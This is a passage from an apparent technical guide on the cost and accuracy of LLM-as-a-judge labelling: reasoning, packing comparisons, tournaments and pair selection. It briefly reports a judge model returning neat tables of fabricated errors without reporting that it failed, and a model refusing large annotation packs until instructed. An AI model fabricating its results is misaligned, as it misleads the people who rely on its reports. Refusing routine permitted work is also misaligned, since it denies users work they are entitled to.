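Reasoning was the most accurate method overall and added 10.5 points for less than twice the computation. Asking the judge three times added less than one point for three times the computation, as we would expect if the judge mostly repeats its mistakes. The reference answers added about six points, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them, and the computation figure appears to leave out the computation used to write them.

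The study measured computation, and a comparison at current prices would come out differently. Worked examples are the same in every call, so a provider can cache them. Adding enough of them to increase the work eightfold would add about 14,000 tokens to the example 2,000-token call. At Astra's cached rate, those tokens cost the same as 700 ordinary ones, while 300 tokens of reasoning cost the same as 1,500 ordinary ones. The worked examples would therefore cost less than the reasoning, but they would still add less than half as much accuracy.

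Reasoning helped mostly on difficult pairs. It raised accuracy only from 95.1 to 96.1 percent on ordinary chat, but from 60.1 to 78.8 percent on chat pairs chosen to be difficult and from 77.1 to 96.1 percent on maths and coding problems. For safety questions, a written scoring guide worked better than reasoning (95.3 against 87.7 percent). Reasoning also made the judge less sensitive to presentation. The share of verdicts that stayed the same rose from 83 to 91 percent when the answers changed places, and from 74 to 83 percent when the worse answer was padded.

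Jayarao and colleagues suggest using bare verdicts for easy pairs and reasoning for the rest, which is a cheap form of escalation. But reasoning doesn't turn a very weak judge into a good one. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored below 50 percent on the difficult chat pairs with or without it.

These gains may be smaller on arena-style data, where many close pairs are matters of taste, than on RewardBench, whose difficult pairs have a right answer that a careful judge can find. Reasoning could still help with the close arena pairs that are factual. With a small judge, it adds only about $30 to the cost of judging the example in both orders at the normal price, so there is little reason to leave it out.

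Buyers of frontier judges may not be able to turn reasoning off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the page for the previous flagship, lists reasoning settings from low to max, with no option to turn it off. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a directory entry, reports that the newer model also rejects requests to disable reasoning. The bare-verdict row in the price table is therefore a lower limit that Astra customers may not be able to reach. They pay for reasoning tokens as output, even if the instructions ask for a single letter. At 1,000 reasoning tokens per call, judging the example's pairs in both orders would cost $11,200 at the normal price, twice the highest figure in the table. The length of the reasoning can affect a frontier judge's cost more than the bulk discount does, so it is worth measuring on a few hundred pairs before submitting the whole job.

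### Why a second run gives different labels

Rerunning the same job may produce slightly different labels, even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable next token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) attributes this mainly to variation in how many requests a server processes together. These requests come from many customers, and their number depends on how busy the server is. This group of requests is also called a "batch", but the size of a customer's bulk job doesn't determine its size.

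The size of the group affects how the hardware splits up long sums. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. This usually doesn't change the output, but if two possible next tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one ranks first, and everything the model writes afterwards may change too.

Thinking Machines sent one request about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave "New York City". When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that the number of requests processed together no longer affected the results, all 1,000 replies were identical. This made the model slower. A test on a smaller model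 took 42 seconds with an improved version of the rewritten calculations, compared with 26 seconds with the standard software.

When the judge gives only a verdict, this variation should change the label only if the judge was almost equally likely to choose either answer. Small differences have many more chances to change the label when the judge explains its reasoning first, because one changed word early in the explanation can lead to a different conclusion. The changes have no obvious connection to which model wrote an answer, so they should add a little noise to a ranking without favouring any model.

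Anyone who wants to reproduce a result should keep the original replies, since a second run probably won't match them row for row. Relabelling 1,000 random pairs shows how many labels change between runs. This costs about $56 at the normal price, using the frontier judge with reasoning and showing it each pair in both orders.

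## Putting several comparisons in one prompt

Unlike bulk jobs and caching, putting several comparisons in one prompt changes the text that the judge reads. The saving depends on how long the instructions are relative to the material being judged, and it is modest for ordinary chat answers.

### The size of the saving

Let I be the length of the instructions and L the length of one comparison, both in tokens. A comparison judged alone takes I + L input tokens. In a pack of b comparisons, it takes L tokens plus its share of the instructions, I/b. Packing therefore cuts the input by

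saving = I × (1 − 1/b) / (I + L)

The table shows the saving when the instructions take 500 tokens and each item is a 50-token tweet, an early arena comparison (about 633 tokens at the averages Chiang and colleagues measured) or the 1,500-token comparison in the running example.

| Pack size | Tweet | Early arena comparison | Example comparison | Prompt length in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
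| 2 | 45% | 22% | 12.5% | 3,500 tokens |
| 5 | 73% | 35% | 20% | 8,000 tokens |
| 25 | 87% | 42% | 24% | 38,000 tokens |
| 100 | 90% | 44% | 25% | 150,500 tokens |

The saving cannot exceed I/(I + L), the instructions' share of a single prompt. In the example, that limit is 25 percent, and putting five comparisons in one prompt saves 20 percent. Going from five comparisons to 25 saves another 4 percentage points but makes the prompt nearly five times as long.

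In the example, input for the frontier judge costs $1,600 in one order at the normal price, and packs of five save $320 of that. With the small judge, they save $4. Each comparison still needs its own verdict and explanation, so output still adds to the bill. At 300 output tokens per comparison, packing cuts the frontier judge's total bill by 11 percent, from $2,800 to $2,480. The bill might fall further if the judge writes less reasoning for each comparison in a pack, but shorter reasoning could make the labels worse.

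Caching the instructions can save about as much as putting ten comparisons in one prompt, and the judge still sees only one comparison at a time. When the cache works, 1,024 tokens of instructions cost as much as 51 ordinary tokens per call. In a pack of ten, each comparison's share of the original 500 tokens of instructions is 50 tokens.

Early results made packing look better than it does now. In *Batch Prompting*, Cheng, Kasai and Yu (2023) put twelve worked examples in every prompt, so most of the text was the same from one question to the next. Putting six questions in each prompt cut the cost by up to a factor of five.

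### A test on tweets

The best evidence that packing is safe comes from Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*. They used 3,962 tweets about content moderation that two trained research assistants had labelled, with a further step to settle disagreements. Eight models from four companies labelled the tweets in packs of 1, 5, 10, 25, 50, 100, 250, 500 and 1,000. The four separate questions were whether a tweet was relevant, whether it presented moderation as a problem or a solution, what stance it took on a US law called Section 230, and what its topic was. Not every tweet had a human label for every question.

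Six of the eight models lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy when they received tweets in packs of 100 instead of one at a time, while token costs fell by more than 80 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 never lost more than 1.1 points, even in packs of 1,000, where the Google and Alibaba models lost 3 to 4. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano lost 27 to 36 points in packs of 250 or more, and a program could not read many of their replies. For the other six models, unreadable output never exceeded 1.5 percent.

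The two models that collapsed were the only ones that reasoned before answering and ran at temperature 1, where the choice of each token is partly random. The researchers could not turn off the reasoning or change the temperature. GPT-5-nano also refused some of the large packs until the researchers added an instruction to comply. The study doesn't show which of these differences caused the collapse, but the result is a concern for anyone planning to pack comparisons for a frontier judge, since reasoning reportedly can't be turned off in GPT-6.2 Astra either.

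The effect also depended on the question. On the yes-or-no question about relevance, most models lost 5 to 9 points by a pack size of 1,000. On the topic question, which had six categories, several models became more accurate in larger packs. Pipal and colleagues suggest that the neighbouring tweets helped the models distinguish the categories. The evidence for this is thin. Only 611 tweets had topic labels, so the largest pack sizes needed only one or two calls, and every condition used the same shuffle of the tweets.

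A second experiment put 25 tweets in each prompt and asked several questions about each one. With ten questions, every model except GPT-5-nano stayed within 2.2 points of its accuracy on single questions. With 25 questions, seven models lost between 1.6 and 6.1 points and GPT-5-nano lost 15.5. To test whether prompt length caused the drop, the researchers padded a four-question prompt with background text until it was as long as the 25-question one. Accuracy stayed at the four-question level, so the number of tasks seems to have hurt accuracy more than the number of tokens did. Putting several comparisons in one prompt increases both.

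### Why answer pairs may be harder

Pipal and colleagues point out that they tested only short English tweets on one subject. At 50 tokens each, 25 tweets come to 1,250 tokens, less than one comparison in the example. Their packs of 1,000 tweets contain about as much text as 33 comparisons.

Labelling a comparison is also a different task from labelling a tweet, where the model reads one short text and picks from a fixed list. The judge has to read a prompt and two long answers, then decide which answer is better, and the difference is often small. A pack of 25 comparisons contains 50 answers, half of them called A and half called B, so the judge has many chances to credit an answer with something it read in another.

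Packing seems to reduce accuracy more when the inputs are longer. Cheng and colleagues had Codex, an OpenAI model, answer questions about tables, describing the tables in an average of 24, 58 or 216 tokens. With one question per prompt, the longest descriptions gave the highest accuracy, but their accuracy also fell fastest as the packs grew. The example's comparisons are about seven times as long as those descriptions. Across ten other datasets, packing changed Codex's accuracy by between −4.0 and +3.0 points, but those results use the best pack size for each dataset. Packs of six caused a significant drop on four of the five datasets where the researchers varied the size.

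Accuracy also seems to drop at smaller batch sizes when the task is harder. In *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting*, Xu, Zhao and Xie (2026) gave three Qwen 3 models between 1 and 64 questions per prompt. Accuracy held up with fewer than 16 questions per prompt when the models sorted news stories by topic, but only with fewer than 8 when they solved maths problems. Beyond those sizes it fell steeply, and the smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, did worst. That model also became more expensive with more than 50 questions per prompt, because it started to produce repetitive or malformed text and the buyer pays for every token.

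### Several criteria in one call

When studies of judges have put several questions in one prompt, the questions have mostly been about a single answer rather than separate comparisons. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had judges decide whether answers to medical and scientific questions met each criterion on a list, using either a separate call for each criterion or one call for the whole list. Putting the whole list in one call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. It also lowered agreement between repeated calls on the same answer in seven of the eight.

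The smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B, degraded most. In the single call it accepted more criteria, including more that the answer failed to meet. It was most lenient on criteria in the early and middle parts of the list and least lenient near the end. GPT-OSS-20B changed much less. Accuracy was measured against majority votes of three stronger models, not human judgments.

In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) compared six models' judgements with human labels. On research reports averaging 7,100 tokens, checking several criteria per call changed accuracy only slightly, and sometimes improved it. On records of coding work averaging 49,400 tokens, every model lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria, often by more than ten points.

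A pack of five comparisons is about as long as one of the research reports, and a pack of 33 is about as long as one of the coding records. But the coding records are probably too pessimistic a guide, because a judge may have to look through an entire record to check whether a programming agent followed a rule, whereas everything it needs for one comparison sits together in the prompt. Small packs with a strong judge therefore look fairly safe, while large packs with a cheap judge look risky.

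Swapping the two answers in a pair corrects for position bias within the pair, but not for any effect of where the pair appears in the prompt. Anyone who judges each pair in both orders should also reshuffle the pairs between the two runs, so that the same pairs don't come first both times. This matters most when the dataset is sorted, because if one model's answers are all near the start of their prompts, an effect of position can look like a difference between models.

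### Missing and invented verdicts

Packing also means that a failed reply can lose more labels, up to all 25 in a pack of 25, instead of the one lost when the judge sees a single comparison at a time.

In *Best of Both Worlds*, Mathur, Popuri and colleagues (2026) had GPT-3.5 sort about 10,000 survey comments into 16 topics. The share of comments for which the model produced no prediction rose from 2.9 percent with ten comments per prompt to 8 percent with 40 and 41.5 percent with 50. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy, stayed at 82 or 83 percent throughout. It would have fallen if missing labels had counted as wrong, so the score does not reflect the failures.

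The bill fell from $7 in packs of ten to $3.70 in packs of 40 and $3.40 in packs of 50. If those figures cover a single pass with no retries, packs of 50 cost more per usable label than packs of 40, at about $5.80 per 10,000 compared with about $4.00. GPT-3.5 is an old model that could handle only short prompts, and most of the newer models in the tweet study had few failures even in packs of 1,000.

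Missing verdicts are worse if the program matches verdicts to comparisons by order. If the judge skips the seventh comparison in a pack of ten and returns nine letters, the program will attach the last three verdicts to the wrong pairs. Numbering the comparisons and asking the judge to repeat each number beside its verdict lets the program catch this error.

A complete reply can also be wrong, and the error hard to notice. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted three errors in each of 150 academic papers, such as replacing "supply chain" with "dolphin choir", and asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them in some of the papers. Gemini found 60 percent of the errors in a test of ten papers but only 2.8 percent in a test of 48.

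This is weak evidence against packing. The model read the papers in groups of eight in the larger test, and in a group of seven and a group of three in the smaller one. It found 15 of the 21 errors in the group of seven, so one extra paper is unlikely to explain the sharp drop in the larger test. The model also had to fetch every paper from a web address, and Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that it may have failed to load some of them.

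Still, the way the model failed is relevant. It returned neat tables of made-up errors instead of reporting a problem. The errors came with page numbers and included a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster". A judge that loses track of a long pack might likewise return a full set of verdicts, including made-up ones. These would be harder to detect, because a program can search a paper for the squirrel but can't tell whether a "B" was made up.

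### When seeing other texts helps

By contrast, the earlier *BatchEval* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 gave scores closer to human ratings when it saw ten texts at once. The model first analysed all ten and then scored each one, with decimals allowed. The researchers repeated this for five rounds, regrouping the texts each time, and averaged the scores.

Scoring dialogue responses several at a time gave an average correlation with human ratings of 0.75, compared with 0.70 for the best method that scored them one at a time. Over four tasks, the correlations were 10.5 percent higher than with the best alternatives, at 64 percent of the cost. Part of the saving came from fewer repeats, since the alternatives scored each text 20 times.

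Which texts were grouped together mattered a lot. The correlation was 0.75 when each group mixed good and bad texts, 0.73 when the groups were random, and 0.67 when the texts in a group had similar scores. A model that sees only mediocre texts has no clear basis for judging what deserves a high mark. *Batch Prompting* found no benefit from grouping similar or varied questions, but those questions had right answers that didn't depend on the others in the batch.

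Search engines need similar scores for how relevant each passage is to a query. *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* (2025) also found that scoring many passages in one call can help. One version of the method shuffles the passages before each repeated call, so that no passage is always in the same position.

These gains probably won't carry over fully to preference labels. A model that scores one text alone has only the written criteria to go by, so seeing other texts gives it a sense of scale. In a pairwise comparison, the second answer already provides a point of reference. Another 24 pairs on unrelated subjects do little to help the judge decide which answer to a question on Japanese etiquette is better. They might show it how small a difference should count as a tie, but that is a minor benefit.

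### Ranking several answers to one prompt

Packing saves much more when the comparisons share more than the instructions, as in Nectar, where GPT-4 ranked all seven answers to a prompt together. At the lengths in the example, one ranking call takes 500 tokens for the instructions, 300 for the user's prompt and 7 × 600 for the answers, or 5,000 in total. Judging the 21 pairs separately, each in only one order, would take 21 × 2,000, or 42,000 tokens. Ranking cuts the input by 88 percent, mostly because the judge reads each answer once instead of six times.

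Putting several comparisons in one judge prompt would cut the input for Nectar's 183,000 prompts from 7.7 billion tokens to 915 million. At the frontier judge's normal price, the input would cost about $7,300 instead of $61,500.

A ranking call has its own position bias. The Decoder reports that GPT-4 tended to score the first and second answers highest, and that Nectar's creators had to work around this. One remedy is to make seven calls and rotate the list by one place each time, so every answer appears once in every position. That takes 35,000 tokens, which is still less than judging each of the 21 pairs in only one order.

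This method won't work on ordinary arena votes, where each prompt has only two answers and therefore one pair. Ranking answers from several rows together would make no sense, because an answer about business cards can't be better or worse than one about sorting a list in Python. A buyer could have other models answer the same prompts, but the new pairs would have no human votes to check against, and five more 600-token answers from a frontier model would cost 12 cents, three times as much as the input for ranking all seven.

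The 21 labels from a ranking also contain less information than 21 separate verdicts. Seven answers can be ranked in 5,040 ways, but 21 A-or-B verdicts can be combined in more than two million. The extra combinations contradict themselves, such as X beating Y, Y beating Z and Z beating X. Judges produce such loops when they see pairs one at a time, and a loop is a useful sign that the answers are close. A ranking can't contain a loop, so its labels may overstate the judge's certainty.

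The errors within a ranking are also correlated. If their average correlation is only 0.1, the 21 labels are worth about 21 / (1 + 20 × 0.1), or seven, independent ones. A confidence interval should use the prompt, not the pair, as its unit, because counting 3.8 million pairs as separate observations would make the interval far too narrow.

### Testing a pack size

No published study appears to have tested judging several pairs per prompt on arena-style data. A buyer who wants to do this therefore has to run a pilot, and the anchor pairs are the obvious choice for it because they already have human labels.

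Suppose there are 500 pairs. The judge labels all of them in packs of 1, 2, 5 and 10, with each pair's answers in both orders, and the buyer reshuffles the pairs for every run. Because every pack size uses the same pairs, a difference in agreement can't come from one size having easier pairs. With the frontier judge and 300 output tokens per comparison, the pilot costs about $52 as a bulk job.

A test on 500 human-labelled pairs won't detect small losses in agreement from packing several comparisons into one prompt. If packing flips 10 percent of the verdicts between right and wrong, the standard error of the change in agreement is √(0.10 / 500), or 1.4 percentage points, so a real loss of 2 points could easily go unnoticed. Using 2,000 pairs would halve the standard error, but the extra human labels would cost about $1,500.

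Unlabelled pairs can provide a more sensitive check. The buyer can judge a few thousand of them singly twice, then once in packs. If 3 percent of the labels change between the two single runs but 9 percent change with packing, the packs are affecting the verdicts. This doesn't show which verdicts are better, but if packing changes hardly any labels, it can't be doing much harm. The buyer can also check whether the longer answer wins more often in packs, because a judge that processes each pair less thoroughly may rely more on superficial features such as length.

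Pipal and colleagues tested whether a pair's place in the pack affected accuracy by splitting each pack into fifths and comparing them. In a pilot with shuffled pairs, the agreement rate, the share of ties and the share of A verdicts should be about the same in every fifth if place has no effect. With packs of ten and 500 pairs in both orders, each fifth has only 200 verdicts, so the unlabelled pairs are useful here too.

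The buyer should count verdicts that are missing, duplicated or attached to a comparison number that isn't in the prompt, and divide the bill by the number of usable labels. Recording how many tokens the judge uses on each comparison will also show whether putting several in one prompt is shortening its reasoning.

How much accuracy to give up depends on what the labels are for. In the example, packs of ten would save $360 on a bulk job with the frontier judge in both orders. Suppose they also lower the agreement rate from 85 to 83 percent. The formula from Dorner and colleagues implies that about 53 extra anchor labels would offset the loss when estimating one win rate between evenly matched models, so packing would still be worthwhile. A leaderboard of fifty models with 500 anchor labels each would need about 1,300 extra, which would cost far more than packing saves.

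For training data, the loss of accuracy means about 2,000 more wrong labels among the 100,000. Packing would save 18 cents for each additional wrong label, but replacing one with a human label would cost about a dollar, even if the buyer knew which labels were wrong.

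## Choosing which pairs to label

Labelling only some of the pairs also reduces the cost. Choosing them at random costs nothing and gives an unbiased sample of the dataset, so a method for prioritising pairs has to improve on a random sample of the same size by enough to justify its extra cost. Which pairs to choose also depends on what the labels are for.

For ranking models, labels on close matches should be the most informative. Under Bradley–Terry, one label gives p(1 − p) of information about the difference in strength between two models, where p is the chance that the first model wins. That is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 for one that the first model wins 90 percent of the time, so a label on the even match gives nearly three times as much information.

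This argument is weaker with a model judge, which makes more mistakes on close contests. If the judge reverses a fraction e of the results, the information becomes

(1 − 2e)² × p²(1 − p)² / (r(1 − r))

where r is the win rate that the labels show. Suppose the judge reverses 30 percent of results in the even match and 5 percent in the lopsided one. The two figures are then 0.04 and 0.05, and the close contest has lost its advantage.

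Pairs with a clear gap in quality may be more useful for training. If two answers are almost equally good, the label is close to random, and a model can't learn much from it.

### Tournaments for 20 models

Suppose 20 models have answered the same 500 prompts. The cheapest common design picks one model as a fixed baseline, compares the other 19 with it, and ranks them by win rate. A round-robin compares every model with every other. A Swiss-style tournament pairs models with similar results so far, which avoids most lopsided comparisons. In a knockout, the loser of each match drops out.

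The costs below use the running example's prices for bulk jobs, with reasoning and both presentation orders.

| Design | Comparisons per prompt | Comparisons in total | Frontier judge | Small judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 19 | 9,500 | $266 | $3 |
| Knockout | 19 | 9,500 | $266 | $3 |
| Swiss-style | about 69 | 34,500 | $966 | $12 |
| Round-robin | 190 | 95,000 | $2,660 | $33 |

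The Swiss-style figure assumes that models join the ranking one at a time and that each new model is compared with log₂(M) others, rounded up, where M is the total including the new model. With a small judge, a buyer can run the full round-robin instead.

With an existing arena dataset, the buyer can choose which rows to label but has to generate new answers to hold a tournament.

### Preferences that go in circles

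Ranking models against a fixed baseline assumes that the judge's preferences are transitive, meaning that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, using 20 models' answers to prompts from AlpacaEval. They took three models at a time and counted the prompts on which the judge's three verdicts were inconsistent. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, the verdicts were inconsistent on 4.0 percent of prompts when the models were far apart in quality and 8.5 percent when all three were close. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, they were inconsistent on 21 to 23 percent, however close the models were.

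Few of these cases were true circles. The count includes inconsistent ties, such as preferring A to B and B to C but rating A and C as equal. The researchers treated any probability between 47.5 and 52.5 percent as a tie. Without that rule, GPT-4-Turbo's share was between 0.25 and 2.9 percent. When they averaged the verdicts over all prompts and both presentation orders, there were no circles between whole models. When they used a single call per pair in random order, there was one, in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B.

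Milder inconsistencies still affected the rankings. GPT-4-Turbo, which was also the judge, tied with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68 percent of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4-Turbo should then have won 68 percent against Claude too, but it won 72 percent. When the researchers used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, only 20 percent of the models kept the same rank every time. On average, two of the 20 rankings placed 61 percent of the models in the same position. These figures overstate the differences between the rankings, because when two nearly equal neighbours swap places, both ranks change.

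A round-robin avoids relying on one baseline, but it took ten times as many comparisons to raise the correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking from 0.81 to 0.85. Adjusting the verdicts for answer length raised the correlation much more, to 0.95 with the fixed baseline and 0.96 with the round-robin. Anyone who suspects length bias should therefore correct for it before paying for the extra comparisons.

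The Swiss-style version costs less than the round-robin. It places a new model in a ranking by a kind of binary search, updating the Bradley–Terry strengths as results come in and choosing opponents close to the new model's estimated strength. The twentieth model needs five opponents instead of 19. Xu and colleagues found that the Swiss-style and round-robin rankings matched the human ranking almost equally well. Both of their judges are old, though, and stronger ones may be more consistent.

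### A knockout for every prompt

A single knockout tournament finds a winner but gives little information about how the others rank. In *Arena-Lite*, Son, Oh and colleagues solve this by holding a separate knockout for each prompt, with a new random draw each time, and fitting Bradley–Terry strengths to all the matches. Over hundreds of prompts, the random draws cover nearly every pairing. *Arena-Lite* also argues that comparisons with a baseline are often wasted, because if two models both beat it on a prompt, the results don't show which gave the better answer.

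A test of the knockout method used 19 leading models' answers to 500 prompts. With GPT-4o as judge, the correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking was 0.970 for knockouts and 0.964 for a fixed baseline. With GPT-4o-mini, it was 0.933 and 0.912. The gain was larger with Qwen2.5 7B (0.811 against 0.756), but the two smallest judges did worse with knockouts than with the baseline. With 250 prompts and GPT-4o, the baseline was slightly ahead. Knockouts usually seem slightly better than a fixed baseline at about the same price.

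In a knockout tournament, about half the models play only one match per prompt, so the ranking is least precise at the bottom. A weak model also reaches a second match only on prompts where it did well in the first, so its later results probably overstate its quality.

Son and colleagues found that comparing a new model's answers with the top model's was a more reliable way to add it to an existing ranking than a binary search. This is hard to reconcile with the good results of the Swiss-style method. One possible reason is that in a simple binary search, one wrong result against a model in the middle puts the new model in the wrong half of the ranking.

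### Choosing both the models and the prompts

Tournaments usually give every match the same number of prompts, although some matches are much easier to decide than others. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) uses a sorting algorithm to choose which two models to compare next and a statistical test to decide when to stop. Merge sort, one of the algorithms it uses, needs at most 69 of the 190 possible pairings to rank 20 models.

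The test keeps a score for each of the two models, starting at 1. If the better model is expected to win 60 percent of the time, each label multiplies the winner's score by 1.2 and the loser's by 0.8. The test stops when either score reaches 20, which keeps the chance of choosing the wrong model below 5 percent, however often the buyer checks the scores.

The average change in the logarithm of the better model's score gives a rough estimate of how many labels this takes. At a true win rate of 60 percent, it takes about 150. With the multipliers adjusted to the win rate, it takes about 36 labels at 70 percent and about 600 at 55 percent. The method estimates suitable multipliers from the labels so far. It also allows a higher risk of error on pairs that need many labels to separate, especially nearly tied ones, because putting those in the wrong order does little harm.

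Choosing prompts helped only a little compared with picking them at random. Gemini 3.6 Flash used the prompts and earlier results to predict which model would do better on each prompt, and the method gave priority to prompts likely to produce a clear preference. Across three datasets, this needed fewer labels than random selection in 57 to 59 percent of trials (50 percent would mean no advantage). On the arena data, the standard error was 7 points, so the gain could be due to chance. Choosing the prompts with the most uncertain outcomes was worse than random selection on all three datasets.

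The full method still needed only 9.7 percent of the available votes to rank 46 models in LMArena's set of 140,000 votes. Averaged over pairs of models, its ranking agreed with voters' preferences 61.0 percent of the time, compared with 62.6 percent for a Bradley–Terry ranking fitted to all the votes and 50 percent for a random order. On UltraFeedback, the method used 6.8 percent of the labels, and its ranking agreed with 74.7 percent of preferences, compared with 75.0 percent for the full data.

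A rough ranking evidently doesn't need most of the votes. It is less clear how much of the reduction comes from choosing pairs well, because Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues compare their rankings with one fitted to all the votes, not with one fitted to a random tenth of them. The test also protects only against sampling error, not bias in the judge.

### Looking for large gaps in training data

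Melikidze and colleagues' system chooses training pairs in rounds of 64 prompts. Thirty open models, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, first answer each prompt. A reward predictor, made up of several small networks on top of a fixed language model, then estimates the quality of every answer. The estimate is the average of the networks' scores, and the spread of the scores is the uncertainty.

Next, a selection rule picks two of the 30 answers. A judge, Qwen 3 235B, scores both on UltraFeedback's four criteria, and the answer with the higher average is labelled as preferred. The system then retrains the small networks on a sample of the labels collected so far and moves on to the next 64 prompts.

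Two proposed rules select pairs of answers that may differ widely in quality. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible gap. Suppose the predictor scores answer X at 3 ± 0.5, Y at 1 ± 0.2 and Z at 1.5 ± 1. The largest estimated gap is between X and Y, but DeltaUCB picks X and Z because their scores could be as far apart as 3.5 and 0.5. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws a random score for each answer from within its range and picks the answer with the highest score, then draws again and picks the one with the lowest.

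The same 8-billion-parameter model was trained on the pairs from each rule. The table shows the gain over the starting model for a chat model trained with DPO, averaged over four benchmarks, and for a reward model. Both are scored on scales from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Pair it picks | Chat model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | any two answers | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | the pair with the most uncertain outcome | +0.016 | +0.297 |
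| Double Thompson sampling | two answers likely to be the best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| DRTS | a likely best and a likely worst answer | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | the largest plausible gap | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| DeltaQwen | a 32-billion and a 0.6-billion Qwen 3 model | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Between 5,000 and 10,000 pairs chosen by either gap-seeking rule produced a better chat model than 60,000 random pairs, which is the basis for the claim that one-sixth of the data is enough. The two rules that selected for uncertain outcomes or strong answers produced worse chat models than random choice.

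The gain for reward models is doubtful. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated their own two rules with five random seeds, the reward models' average gains were 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as the gain from random choice in its single run. The chat models still gained 0.114 and 0.101. In the main experiment, though, more than half of DRTS's lead over random choice came from AlpacaEval, which uses a language model as the judge.

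DeltaQwen, which uses no judge and assumes that the larger Qwen model's answer is better, produced the best chat model. For this kind of training, using no judge labels can apparently work as well as carefully choosing which pairs to label. However, DeltaQwen's reward model was by far the worst, and its chat models did less well under two alternatives to DPO.

The gap-seeking rules save labels but require many more answers. At the small model's bulk price, 30 answers to each of 10,000 prompts cost about $50, while two answers to each of 60,000 prompts cost $20. With the frontier judge, answers and labels together would cost about $330 for 10,000 chosen pairs, against $1,700 for 60,000 random ones. With the small judge, the chosen pairs would cost $53 and the random ones $41. Choosing pairs this way saves money when labels are expensive, as they are with frontier judges and people.

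### A test that favoured random choice

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a selection rule in online DPO, where the model in training writes new answers at each step, a judge labels some pairs, and training continues on those labels. The rule keeps the prompts on which the model is least certain what to write, then picks the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. This gap measures how much more training has raised the probability of one answer than of the other.

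Choosing pairs with the rule was not consistently better than choosing them at random in tests on four models of up to 7 billion parameters. With GPT-5 as judge, a Qwen2.5 7B model trained on random pairs beat its starting version 54.7 percent of the time, compared with 49.0 percent for one trained on pairs the rule chose. On prompts about harmlessness, with GPT-5-mini as judge, a Qwen3 1.7B model scored 85.1 percent with random pairs and 66.4 percent with the rule's pairs. The gaps were mostly smaller with a strong reward model as judge. Each cycle of choosing and training took 181 seconds with the rule and 9 seconds without it.

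Choosing pairs made training more stable in some fragile settings. Gemma 2B, trained for harmlessness with one of the weaker reward models as judge, lost an average of 12.4 points on general benchmarks with random pairs but only 0.4 with chosen ones. However, with the same judge on UltraFeedback prompts, Llama 3.2 3B lost 9.4 points with chosen pairs and gained 1.1 with random ones. Each average covers three runs, and the very large spread suggests that one collapsed run could explain either result.

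### Why the results differ

Model size probably doesn't explain the disagreement, since the trained models have 7 and 8 billion parameters. The type of rule doesn't fully explain it either, because Oh and colleagues' rule also selects for large gaps.

The pool of answers seems to matter more than the selection rule. Melikidze and colleagues choose among answers from 30 very different models, so nearly every prompt has both a good answer and a poor one, and random choice often misses such pairs. In online DPO, all the answers come from one model and tend to be similar in quality, so a selection rule can't improve much on random choice.

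The two studies also estimate quality differently. The implicit reward starts at zero for every answer because training hasn't yet changed the model, so early choices based on it are nearly arbitrary. The other study's reward predictor builds on one of Skywork AI's reward models, which was trained on millions of preference pairs. Its good choices therefore depend on labels that somebody else paid for, and a buyer working in an unusual language or specialist field may not have such a model.

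Ordinary arena rows leave even less choice, because a rule can skip a pair with a small gap but can't create one with a larger gap.

### Choosing every pair in advance

Both training studies choose pairs while labels are coming in. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, instead choose them all before buying any labels. They assign each possible pair a probability of selection, set these probabilities to make the following expression as small as possible, and then draw the sample:

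trace(I × Σ⁺)

Here Σ measures how much the selected comparisons would reveal about each direction in which training could change the model, and Σ⁺ is its inverse. I measures how much a change in each direction would affect the model's answers. The expression is large when the comparisons reveal little about the directions that most affect the answers. The researchers prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the trained model's expected shortfall from the best possible model is roughly proportional to this expression divided by the number of labels. They calculate the expression from the starting model, so they need no labels first.

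In simulations, this method beat uniform random sampling, especially with small budgets. Pairing the answers that the starting model was most likely to give did poorly. The researchers also selected half of the 160,800 pairs in Anthropic's HH-RLHF training data and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on them. GPT-4.1 judged this model's answers better than the dataset's preferred answers more often than it did a control model's answers.

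The evidence from language models is weaker than that from simulations. The control in the Anthropic test used "arbitrary" pairs, and in a smaller test on film reviews it used the first 175 comparisons in the pool. Neither is clearly a random sample, and Han and colleagues tested only small models. Still, their method suits bulk jobs because all the labels can be requested in a single job.

### How large a selection round should be

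Methods that learn from earlier labels are harder to run as bulk jobs. Small rounds let the method choose pairs using fresh estimates, but each round has to wait for the previous round's results. At 64 pairs per round, labelling 10,000 pairs takes 157 rounds, which could take 157 days with ordinary bulk jobs or 13 days with the two-hour option.

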